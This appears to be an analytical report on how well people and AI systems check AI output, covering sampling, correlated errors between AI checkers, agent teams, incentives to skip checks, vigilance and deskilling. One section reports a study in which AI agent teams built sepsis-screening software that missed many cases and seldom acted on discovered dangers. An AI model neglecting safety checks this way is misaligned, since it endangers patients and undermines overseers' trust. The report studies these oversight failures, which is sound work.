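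Rare disasters are harder to detect by sampling. If one decision in a million causes a loss of £10 million, the average loss is £10 per decision, ten times the £1 lost to the railway's ordinary mistakes. Yet 3,000 random checks have only a 0.3% chance of including such a decision. Reviewers would need to make about three million checks without finding one to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. They can do better if they know what a disaster would look like. For example, they might read every payment above £10,000 and sample the rest. That would catch a payment with too many zeros, but not a small change to a shared file that later stops every train.

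A sample can also mislead when errors end up where nobody checks. Suppose reviewers read only English and skip claims in other languages, and developers retrain the agent on the reviewers' verdicts. Retraining then corrects mistakes only in the English claims. Over time the sample's error rate falls, while errors in the skipped claims stay as common as before, or become more common if the agent learns shortcuts that reviewers would catch only in English. Fraudsters can speed this up by learning which false claims get through and sending more of them, so last month's error rate is a poor guide to this month's.

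The remedy is to wait until the agent has acted and then draw the sample at random from everything it did, so that neither the agent nor a fraudster can predict what reviewers will read. Managers would also need a new sample whenever the developers change the model. This takes more work than a single round of 3,000 checks, but far less than reading everything.

### When one AI checks another

A second AI system could check the first one's work when nobody can write a formula to check it and people are too slow. How useful this is depends mostly on whether the two systems make the same mistakes.

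Suppose 1% of an agent's work is wrong, and a checker misses 10% of errors regardless of why the agent made them. Then 0.1% of the work is wrong and gets through, and a second such checker would cut that to 0.01%. Now suppose 60% of the errors fall in a blind spot that the agent and all its checkers share, perhaps because they learned the same outdated refund rule. Those errors, 0.6% of the work, always get through. The first checker also misses a tenth of the other errors, which brings the total to 0.64%. The second lowers it only to 0.604%, because it can't catch the errors in the blind spot either.

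| AI checkers | Wrong work that gets through, no shared errors | 30% of errors shared | 60% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One | 0.1% | 0.37% | 0.64% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.307% | 0.604% |
| Three | 0.001% | 0.3007% | 0.6004% |

In the last column, the first checker removes about a third of the errors and the next two remove almost nothing. A manager who assumed that the checkers erred independently would believe that the work, after three checks, was 600 times safer than it really was.

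Catalini and colleagues assume a heavy penalty for such shared errors without measuring it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar the mistakes of more than 350 models are. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would produce a match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so buying the checker from another supplier only partly solves the problem.

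That 60% covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it does not measure the blind spot in the table. If the checker also fails on half of the questions the agent gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it will endorse 30% of the agent's mistakes. On the rest, it gives either the right answer or a different wrong one, and the disagreement gives a person a reason to look. With these numbers, an AI checker is well worth having, but adding a third one would waste money.

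Reviewers can estimate how many errors the checker misses by sampling the work it has approved. Among 3,000 approved pieces of work, they should find about three errors if the checker's errors are independent of the agent's, and about 19 if the two share 60% of their errors. Reviewers can also plant mistakes and count how many the checker catches, though planted mistakes may be easier to notice than natural ones.

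### What self-checking saves

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) calculates how much AI output a firm's staff would need to review, starting with the least confident answers, to keep the remaining errors below 1%. Ahuja tested four AI models on six kinds of financial services paperwork, such as copying the terms of a fund into a form or working out whether an account balances. Each model did each task in three ways. In the first, it just did the task. In the second, it also had to cite its source and state how confident it was. In the third, it did all of this, then checked its output against the source and corrected it. Ahuja ran everything three times.

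| Version | Output a person must review | Average time per run | Cases where errors stayed below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 9.7 seconds | 20 of 20 |
| With sources and confidence | 49% | 11.9 seconds | 17 of 20 |
| With self-checking as well | 44% | 22.1 seconds | 16 of 20 |

Having the model state its confidence therefore saved about half of the reviewing and added two seconds of computing. Self-checking nearly doubled the time again and saved little more reviewing. Accuracy was 94.8% with or without it, as one would expect if a model that misreads a document tends to misread it again. Ahuja concludes that only the self-checking version exceeds the limit on errors, but that conclusion rests on a difference of one case (16 versus 17), and a cautious bank would be uneasy with either version.

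The 100% for the plain version is partly a result of the method, because Ahuja assumes that reviewers can rely only on the model's stated confidence. But every model copied fund terms without a single error, and a firm that had sampled that work for a few weeks would have known it could stop reading all of it. On the balancing task, where average accuracy was about 80%, a sample would have shown that the firm had to keep reading everything. Firms can learn from experience which tasks to trust, and this may reduce review more than asking the model how sure it is. For summaries of long documents, the models' stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

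The study's own answer key was wrong on a question about how to classify a client. As a result, two models that answered correctly were marked wrong, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same error as the key. The automatic checks on the study's numbers all passed because they compared the results with the key. Ahuja found the mistake only after noticing an implausible result.

### Agents that check less in teams

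An AI checker can also fail because it doesn't look. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, each made up of one manager and eight programmers, all nine running on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases, because a missed case is fatal, and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

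No solution could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, and meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if nobody was treated unnecessarily and each patient sent home cost $500, the average would be $1,445 per patient. The experiment measured how agents handled this conflict, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

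Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, built software that caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than software built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and five points or less for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while teams running on the other models fell 12 to 17 points behind. A firm could not have predicted a team's behavior from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

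Srinivasan and colleagues then had the agents review each other's work. In some runs, each programmer had its own reviewer. In others, the programmers reviewed one another or the manager reviewed everything. No part counted as finished until the reviewer approved it. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

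Across the five models, single agents beat teams by 24 points on the sepsis task, and the transcripts suggest why. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete software on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing sick patients, and less likely to act when they did. After accounting for these three behaviours, which explain 84% of the gap, the difference shrank to 4 points. On the news task, the behaviours clearly explained part of the gap for only one of the models. Another Claude model read and labelled the transcripts, so this evidence also relies on AI checking AI.

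The same model noticed the danger when it worked alone, so a shared blind spot can't be the main cause here. Each agent in the team kept to its own part of the job, and none was responsible for checking whether the whole was safe. That makes the problem easier to fix than a gap in what the models know. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught to 32 points above the ordinary team's and slightly above a single agent's. On the news task, however, teams running on one of the models still came out 8 points behind. All the models came from Anthropic, and a lead agent can look only for dangers it can recognise.

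## Whether people skip checks that cost more than they save

A cheap check prevents losses only if somebody does it. Catalini and colleagues and the defenders of liability both treat the decision to check as a calculation about money. A recent model predicts what a worker who calculates this way would do. Records of three episodes show what banks, a health insurer and lawyers did.

### A worker who decides how hard to check

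*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can either do a task by hand or give it to an AI system and choose how much effort to put into checking the result. The worker never gets tired, knows how often the AI is right, and considers only what they personally gain or lose. If they spot an error, they redo the task by hand.

In the paper's default numbers, a success is worth 8 to the worker and a failure costs 6, so turning a failure into a success is worth 14. The worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand, while the AI gets 65% right at no cost. Workers differ in two abilities. Execution efficiency, between 0 and 1, sets the cost of doing a task by hand, which is 5 × (1 − efficiency). Verification reliability sets how much a given effort finds:

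share of AI errors caught = 1 − 1 / (1 + 2 × reliability × effort)

Effort runs from 0 to 1, and each unit costs the worker 1. With a reliability of 1, an effort of 0.5 catches half of the AI's errors and an effort of 1 catches two thirds, so each extra bit of effort catches fewer errors than the one before.

Take a worker with an efficiency of 0.5 and a reliability of 1. Doing the task by hand costs 2.5. It raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, but that is worth only 0.10 × 14 = 1.4, so the worker uses the AI. Catching an error is worth 8, because redoing the task brings in 0.75 × 14 = 10.5 on average and costs 2.5. The AI is wrong on 35% of tasks, so the worker's gain from checking is

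0.35 × 8 × share of AI errors caught − effort

This is largest at an effort of about 0.68, which catches 58% of the AI's errors. The rest get through, so about 15% of all tasks carry an undetected AI error. The same calculation for more accurate AI gives these results:

| AI accuracy | Checking effort | AI errors caught | Tasks with an undetected AI error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.68 | 58% | 14.8% |
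| 80% | 0.39 | 44% | 11.2% |
| 90% | 0.13 | 21% | 7.9% |
| 95% | 0 | 0% | 5.0% |

As the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 90%, its errors fall by more than two thirds, but the errors that get through fall by only about half, because the worker checks less. The worker stops checking altogether when accuracy reaches just below 94%.

A task is about a third as likely to carry an undetected error when the AI is 95% accurate as when it is 65% accurate. If the better AI leads a deployer to run more than three times as many tasks, the total number of undetected errors goes up. The threshold is four times as many tasks if the count includes those that the worker redoes and gets wrong, which are about 5% of the total at 65% accuracy. The railway in the first section increased its volume tenfold.

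The worker's employer would want more checking than this. With the default numbers, turning a failure into a success is worth 26 to the employer, which bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort, so it would want some checking until the AI was right 99.2% of the time. When the AI is right between 94% and 99.2% of the time, a sensible worker therefore skips checks that would be worthwhile for the employer.

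Effort declines smoothly in the table, but behaviour can also change abruptly when a worker switches between doing the task and delegating it. Suppose two workers are bad at checking, with a reliability of 0.1. One has an efficiency of 0.73 and does every task by hand, because this worker spends 1.35 on each and the extra accuracy is worth 1.4. The other has an efficiency of 0.71 and would spend 1.45 on each, so this worker gives everything to the AI and checks nothing. The first worker fails on 25% of tasks and the second on 35%, although their abilities are almost identical.

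A more accurate AI can lower the success rate in the same way. If the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, the first worker gains only 0.7 per task by working by hand, so that worker now delegates everything too, and the success rate drops from 75% to 70%.

Some of this abruptness comes from assuming that all tasks are alike. Huang and colleagues find that the switch becomes gradual if heavy reliance on AI carries a small extra cost. A firm whose workers differ widely would probably also see a gradual change. The gap between what the worker and the employer want exists whether the switch is abrupt or gradual.

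One remedy in the paper is to pay workers for checking. In its example, a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort would reduce undetected errors from 14.8% to 13.2% of tasks when the AI is 65% accurate, and would keep the worker checking until the AI reached 95% accuracy. But the employer has to be able to see that the worker checked. American mortgage lenders had a procedure meant to guarantee this, but people signed without checking.

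### Sworn statements that nobody read

In 23 American states and other jurisdictions, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a house. An employee swears in an affidavit, before a notary, that the lender holds the mortgage and that the borrower has fallen behind. Judges usually decide these cases on paper, without a trial, so that employee may be the last person able to catch a mistake. The Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* describes testimony from the summer of 2010 that cast doubt on whether the people who swore they knew the facts actually did.

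The best-known witness was Jeffrey Stephan, who led the team that signed documents at the lender GMAC Mortgage. In the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he said he handled about 400 documents a day. He compared the amounts owed with a computer record, but didn't read every paragraph, look at the attachments or appear before the notary. He estimated that an affidavit took him five to ten minutes, so 400 would take at least 33 hours. Not all the documents were affidavits, but handling 400 in an eight-hour day allows an average of 72 seconds each. His pay didn't depend on volume, and he understood his method to be company policy.

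Wells Fargo's records show most clearly that the lender was saving money. *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), by the inspector general of the US housing department (HUD), reports that some employees signed up to 600 documents a day. In March 2008 management cut the time for processing affidavits from about a week to one or two days. An email encouraged signers to set aside 30 minutes a day. They often had more than 100 affidavits to sign in a morning, which would leave less than 18 seconds for each.

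One manager then had her staff read and verify every affidavit before signing, and planned to show over two weeks how many people the job needed. Within days the backlog was so large that her superiors found out and told her to go back to signing unread documents. The inspectors also met a few signers who said they verified the facts, and those employees had signed very few affidavits.

Even with more time, the signers might not have been able to check the documents well. Wells Fargo gave some of them the title "vice president of loan documentation" only so that they could sign. One had previously worked in a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller, and most told the inspectors that their education and earlier jobs hadn't prepared them for the task. In the model's terms, their verification reliability was low, so they had little to gain by trying harder.

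The affidavits contained mistakes. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), which covers five lenders, reports that JPMorgan Chase could produce records to support the debt in only four of 36 affidavits, and three of those four were wrong. One notary said Bank of America expected 75 to 80 notarised documents an hour. The inspectors reviewed seven of the bank's affidavits and found interest errors ranging from $16 to $470.

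Suppose a proper check would have taken ten more minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour. That is $5 per document, or $600,000 a year for someone who signs 10,000 a month. Skipping these checks would have saved the employers of a hundred such signers $60 million a year. In February 2012 the five lenders agreed to a $25 billion settlement. More than $20 billion of this was relief for borrowers, such as lower loan balances, and the lenders would probably never have collected some of that money. Even without that portion, the settlement was many times larger than any plausible saving from skipped checks.

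Skipping the checks therefore ended up costing the lenders more than it saved, though that may not have been apparent in 2008. At the time, lawyers were pressing managers for faster paperwork, and no penalty seemed likely.

Exposure changed the foreclosure process quickly. By the end of October 2010, three of the five lenders had announced pauses in foreclosures or evictions, and Wells Fargo had begun to train its signers. According to a separate review by the HUD Office of Inspector General (2012), CitiMortgage reviewed about 4,000 pending affidavits that staff might have signed without a notary present, and expected to refile them. The settlement later banned volume bonuses that encouraged haste.

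But Chase carried on with the same practice in a neighbouring department well after the settlement. National Mortgage News' *JPM to pay $50M settlement for robo-signing, other bankruptcy fouls* reports that, over two years ending in late 2013, it sent borrowers in bankruptcy about 50,000 notices of changed payments, signed by people who couldn't verify them. Chase admitted that the signers had signed under penalty of perjury without reviewing the notices, according to HousingWire's *DOJ fines JPMorgan Chase $50 million for robo-signing*. The new settlement cost it about $1,000 per notice, although part of the money was for other faults. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Trustee Program Reaches $50 Million Settlement with JPMorgan Chase* adds that Chase had to accept an independent reviewer, which suggests that officials no longer thought a fine was enough.

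Regulators also tried to have the missing checks done afterwards. In 2011 and 2012 they required 16 mortgage companies to hire consultants to search old foreclosure files for errors. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014), by Congress's auditors, says that regulators ended the search in 2013 at all but one company, before the consultants had finished working out which borrowers the errors had harmed. Those companies instead paid $3.9 billion to about 4.4 million borrowers, or less than $900 each on average, and provided $6 billion in measures to prevent foreclosures.

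### Insurance claims denied in bulk

Health insurers usually pay only for treatment they consider medically necessary. The American insurer Cigna reviews some claims with a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* repeats these figures, along with Cigna's reply that ProPublica's article was "misleading and inflammatory".

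At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. The speed suggests that doctors didn't read the patients' files, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong. If the software only applied a clear rule about which treatments a plan covers for each diagnosis, reading the files might seldom have changed the decision.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. They say that California law requires an insurer to examine each claim individually (InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*). In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse Cigna of denying claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna (2025) denies that it broke the law and that PxDx is an "algorithm".

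The incentives here differ from those at the mortgage lenders. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies $100 claims, and one patient in ten appeals and wins. The insurer keeps an average of $90 per claim. A check that found the mistake would cost it that $90, even if the check were free. The cheaper checks hoped for in the previous section would therefore make no difference to an insurer that considered only this money. The calculation doesn't apply to every Cigna customer, because some employers pay their staff's claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. Then the employer keeps the money, and the insurer mainly saves its doctors' time.

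The lawsuit has not led to a penalty, so it can't yet show whether one would change Cigna's behaviour. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case go ahead but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, while allowing the patients to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News reports that he also dismissed three patients' claims because, by Cigna's account, PxDx had not evaluated their insurance claims. Another patient left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, leaving two named plaintiffs. In a second *Joint Stipulation* (2026), of 24 August, both sides asked for more time. After three years of litigation, they were still gathering evidence and arguing about whether the two plaintiffs can represent other patients, and the court had not ruled on the merits.

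### Court filings that cite invented cases

A lawyer with access to a legal database can usually find out within minutes whether a cited decision exists. In a Social Security appeal in Arizona, nobody checked in time. Cronkite News (2025) reports that 12 of the 19 cases in the lawyer's brief were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Three of them carried the initials of real judges who had never decided such a case. The court sanctioned the lawyer in August 2025. American federal rules already treated a lawyer's signature as an assurance that they had made reasonable inquiries.

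The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It had about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 12 October 2026 the total had tripled to 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the legal software company Vaquill AI (2026). The database leaves out inventions that no court noticed, so it doesn't measure what share of filings contain them.

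Penalties vary widely. Charlotin records that a Californian court fined a lawyer $2,500 in October 2024 and ordered disclosure to the state bar, after the lawyer admitted drafting a motion with AI and not verifying the citations. In several entries from October 2025, people without a lawyer got only a warning. American Legal Blogger (2026) puts American penalties at over $145,000 for the first three months of 2026. Charlotin's database grew by about 640 cases between late December and April, and roughly two thirds of its cases are American, so the average penalty per American case was probably a few hundred dollars.

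Skipping the citation check is a poor gamble for a lawyer. If checking 20 citations takes an hour that the lawyer could otherwise bill at $300, and the fine is $2,500, skipping the check saves money on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 12%. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites Magesh and colleagues (2025), who found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Even at 17%, if errors are independent, ten unchecked answers have an 84% chance of including at least one hallucination, and the opposing lawyer has good reason to look for it. A damaged reputation or a complaint to the bar can also cost far more than the fine.

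The risk of losing the case is smaller than one might expect. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*, Charlotin says some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. A New York judge complains in the same article that the other side and the court bear the burden of the wasted time.

If skipping is a bad gamble, many of these lawyers must have misjudged the odds or let their attention lapse. Huang and colleagues extend their model to allow for misjudgement. In the earlier example, a worker who believes that the AI is 95% accurate when it is 65% accurate checks nothing, and lets errors through on 35% of tasks instead of 15%. The cost of checking doesn't explain every case. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious firms on Wall Street, can easily pay someone to look up citations, but it filed an emergency motion with invented ones in 2026. The economist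 Carl Benedikt Frey writes in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) that opposing lawyers caught the errors and the firm's own review process did not.

The number of cases is still rising, so sanctions probably haven't solved the problem. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, observes that it persists despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Sanctions may still have some effect, since far more people now use AI to write filings and judges have learned what to look for, both of which would raise the count. Courts also can't threaten to take away the licences of people who aren't lawyers, and only 496 of the 1,598 cases that American Legal Blogger counted by June 2026 involved lawyers.

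Some courts have responded by requiring people to promise that they have checked their filings. Florida changed its rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, and a federal judge in Texas requires lawyers to certify that they have checked any AI-drafted language using traditional research. Stephan's affidavits were promises of this kind too. The new promises may work better because anyone with a legal database can check a citation, whereas a homeowner had no easy way to check a lender's accounts.

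### People who checked anyway

All three episodes became known because somebody had skipped a check. Firms that check properly rarely end up in court over their checks, so these cases can't show how often people skip them.

Experimental evidence is more mixed. Frey describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects. Those with access to AI tools took about 19% longer, largely because they spent the time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. They kept checking even when it took more time than the AI had saved. The tools dated from early 2025, so the trial is a poor guide to how fast programmers work with AI now, but it is more useful as evidence about behaviour. The programmers would have had to deal with bad code in their own projects, whereas a signer at Wells Fargo would probably never hear about a bad affidavit again.

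Huang and colleagues also apply their model to a clinician who read 38 chest X-rays both with and without AI. The clinician spent 117 seconds per case with the AI's output and 173 seconds without it. Using the model, they estimate that about 107 of the 117 seconds went to checking, and that this checking caught only 9% of the AI's errors. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI, while the AI by itself did so in 14. Differences of two or three cases could easily be chance, and the paper presents the exercise as an illustration. Still, a deployer that measured only the time spent on checking would have seen no sign of a problem.

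## Whether human checkers stay attentive and skilled

A checker can spend a long time on a piece of work and still miss its errors, as the clinician reading X-rays did. The checker's attention may have drifted, or they may lack the skill to recognise the error, perhaps because a machine now does the work from which people used to learn it. The difference matters because a rest or a better screen may restore attention within minutes, while a lost skill can take years to rebuild.

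### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force suspected that radar operators searching for submarines missed more of them the longer they were on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). For two hours, men watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, one a second. They had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, which it did twelve times each half hour at irregular intervals. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. They still knew what a double jump looked like, so the decline was in their attention rather than their skill.

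Lisanne Bainbridge, another psychologist, applied such findings to automated factories and cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then rely on people to notice when the automation fails. According to Naito's summary of her argument in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), people are left with the work that suits them least, which is monitoring a system that usually works and stepping in when it fails in an unfamiliar way. Bainbridge added that operators who seldom take control lose the ability to do it well. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in training.

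Rare errors are also harder to catch than common ones, even on a short watch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images resembling airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. A 2007 follow-up by Wolfe's group found that when tools were rare, people became more inclined to answer that nothing was there, but no worse at telling a tool from other objects.

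If reviewers of AI work behaved like these volunteers, a more accurate AI would still reduce undetected errors, but by less than it reduced errors overall. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, reviewers would miss 16% of the errors, leaving undetected errors in 1.6% of the work. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, they would miss 30% of the errors, leaving undetected errors in 0.3% of the work. A tenfold drop in errors would therefore reduce undetected errors only about fivefold. A deployer could still estimate the AI's error rate by sampling its work, as long as the deployer knew what share of the errors its reviewers missed.

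### When a machine suggests the answer

Mackworth's men had to find the signal themselves, but someone who checks an AI's work starts from an answer that already looks finished, which can make errors even harder to notice. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it.

Several randomised trials have found that clinicians diagnose less accurately when current kinds of AI give them wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes one in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Doctors whose version of ChatGPT gave advice with serious planted errors scored significantly lower than those who got error-free advice. In a study of 457 clinicians, described in *From model failure to system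 harm*, systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of an image the AI had relied on didn't significantly reduce this effect.

Experience gives checkers some protection against wrong suggestions. *The Institutional Window* (2026), a paper on keeping people able to work without AI, cites a 2023 study of mammogram readers. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion they were given was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers also did much worse with wrong suggestions, but still got nearly half of those scans right. These figures only compare results with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how well the readers would have done alone. They do suggest that a less skilled workforce would also be easier to mislead.

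Part of the bias comes from the effort of correcting errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI more favourably. The effect of extra work fits the previous section's economic account of rational skipping. The effect of attitude could fit it too, if people who like AI also expect it to be right more often.

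In all these trials, the researchers deliberately gave bad advice, and often a lot of it. The trials therefore show that wrong advice can mislead trained people, but not how often it does so in a hospital where the advice is usually right. Wolfe's results suggest that people there might miss a larger share of the errors, because they would expect them less.

*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies done as part of ordinary work at a Montreal hospital. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In their first three procedures of the day, doctors found at least one adenoma in 49.9% of patients when they used the software and 39.4% when they didn't. From the fourth procedure on, the software made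 little difference (39.9% with it and 40.9% without), perhaps because doctors had tired of its alerts.

Time pressure also weakens checks. Naito cites evidence that when a promotion reduces the hours a patent examiner gets for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and weaker ones. Naito also calculates that if the reviewing workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones an overload by only 2.6 years.

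### What it costs to keep a checker alert

An employer could try paying checkers to stay attentive, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that this costs more as the AI improves, a result they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version.

In their model, a reviewer chooses an effort between 0 and 1, which determines the probability of finding the AI's errors. The employer can't see the effort, only whether the final answer is right. In the simplest case, the probability of finding an error equals the effort, and the effort costs the reviewer half its square. If the cost is in pounds, an effort of 0.5 catches half the errors and costs the reviewer 12.5p.

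Suppose the employer pays a reward for each correct decision. Extra effort raises the chance of a reward only when the AI was wrong, so

effort = reward × AI error rate

To get an effort of 0.5 from a reviewer, the reward has to be £5 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and £500 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time, though the work costs the reviewer 12.5p in both cases. Yin and colleagues show that under any scheme that bases payment only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as errors become rarer. The minimum they prove for more elaborate schemes of this kind rises much more slowly.

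Their solution is to plant errors. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a known fraction of tasks and pays a bonus whenever the reviewer corrects one. Effort then equals the planted fraction times the bonus, whatever the AI's own error rate. With errors in 5% of tasks and a bonus of £10, effort is again 0.5:

| AI error rate | Reward needed per correct decision | Average bonus per decision with planted errors |
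|---|---|---|
| 10% | £5 | 25p |
| 1% | £50 | 25p |
| 0.1% | £500 | 25p |

The paradox depends on a rule that pay can't fall below zero. At the 0.1% rate, if the employer could fine the reviewer £500 for each missed error, the fines would also average only 25p per decision, and a slightly higher wage would make up for them. Few clerks would accept a £500 fine for one bad refund, but licensed professionals already risk their careers over a serious mistake, so the paradox should affect them less.

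The model also describes someone who works only for money. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an employer facing the paradox might reasonably delay better AI, accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The article recommends another option, AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so people know which tasks to check.

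### Measures that help people pay attention

Some remedies have measured benefits. When Mackworth let men rest for half an hour between half-hour watches, their performance did not decline. In 2007, Wolfe's group found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback made people less likely to miss rare targets afterwards, even without further feedback. This supports planting errors even when checkers' pay doesn't depend on catching them.

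Planted errors have to resemble real ones, though. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the AI has made, and note that reviewers may learn to spot the tests. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on the time AI saves, cites evidence that tests with planted defects can overstate how many natural ones a reviewer catches.

Better displays can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors judged six cases with ChatGPT's advice, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light that warned them when the advice looked doubtful. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light was based on the average rating given by three other AI models, so it would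 be least useful on errors that all the models share.

Giving people more to read is less promising. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how people check an AI agent that operates a computer. When the display listed each of the agent's steps and added summaries, people missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating staff between assisted and unassisted work, having them practise regularly without AI, and not letting anyone approve an action they would gain from. These proposals are sensible, and Mackworth's results on rest periods lend some support to rotation, but the paper reports no measurements of how well the proposals work when people use AI.

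### Whether skills fade

In 2013, American aviation regulators urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because automation had eroded their skills, according to an article in Social Europe.

The best-known evidence about AI comes from four Polish clinics. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics introduced detection software at the end of 2021 and switched it on only on days set by a separate trial. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

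The study did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and the clinics were busier in the later one. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they looked. Even with AI, detection in the second period was 25.3%, below the rate doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. A heavier workload could explain lower detection both with and without AI, but so could a general loss of concentration.

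The fall was also largest at the clinics with the highest starting rates, where rates would tend to drop by chance alone. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per procedure barely changed.

Even if AI caused the whole drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and three months of using AI on some days is a short time to forget how to recognize an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused, which would be a problem of attention rather than skill.

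A Norwegian follow-up supports that reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. It counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
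|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but their lasting gain was not significant once the analysis adjusted for differences between patients. When researchers measured unaided work, the doctors in Poland were still using AI on other days, whereas those in Norway had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

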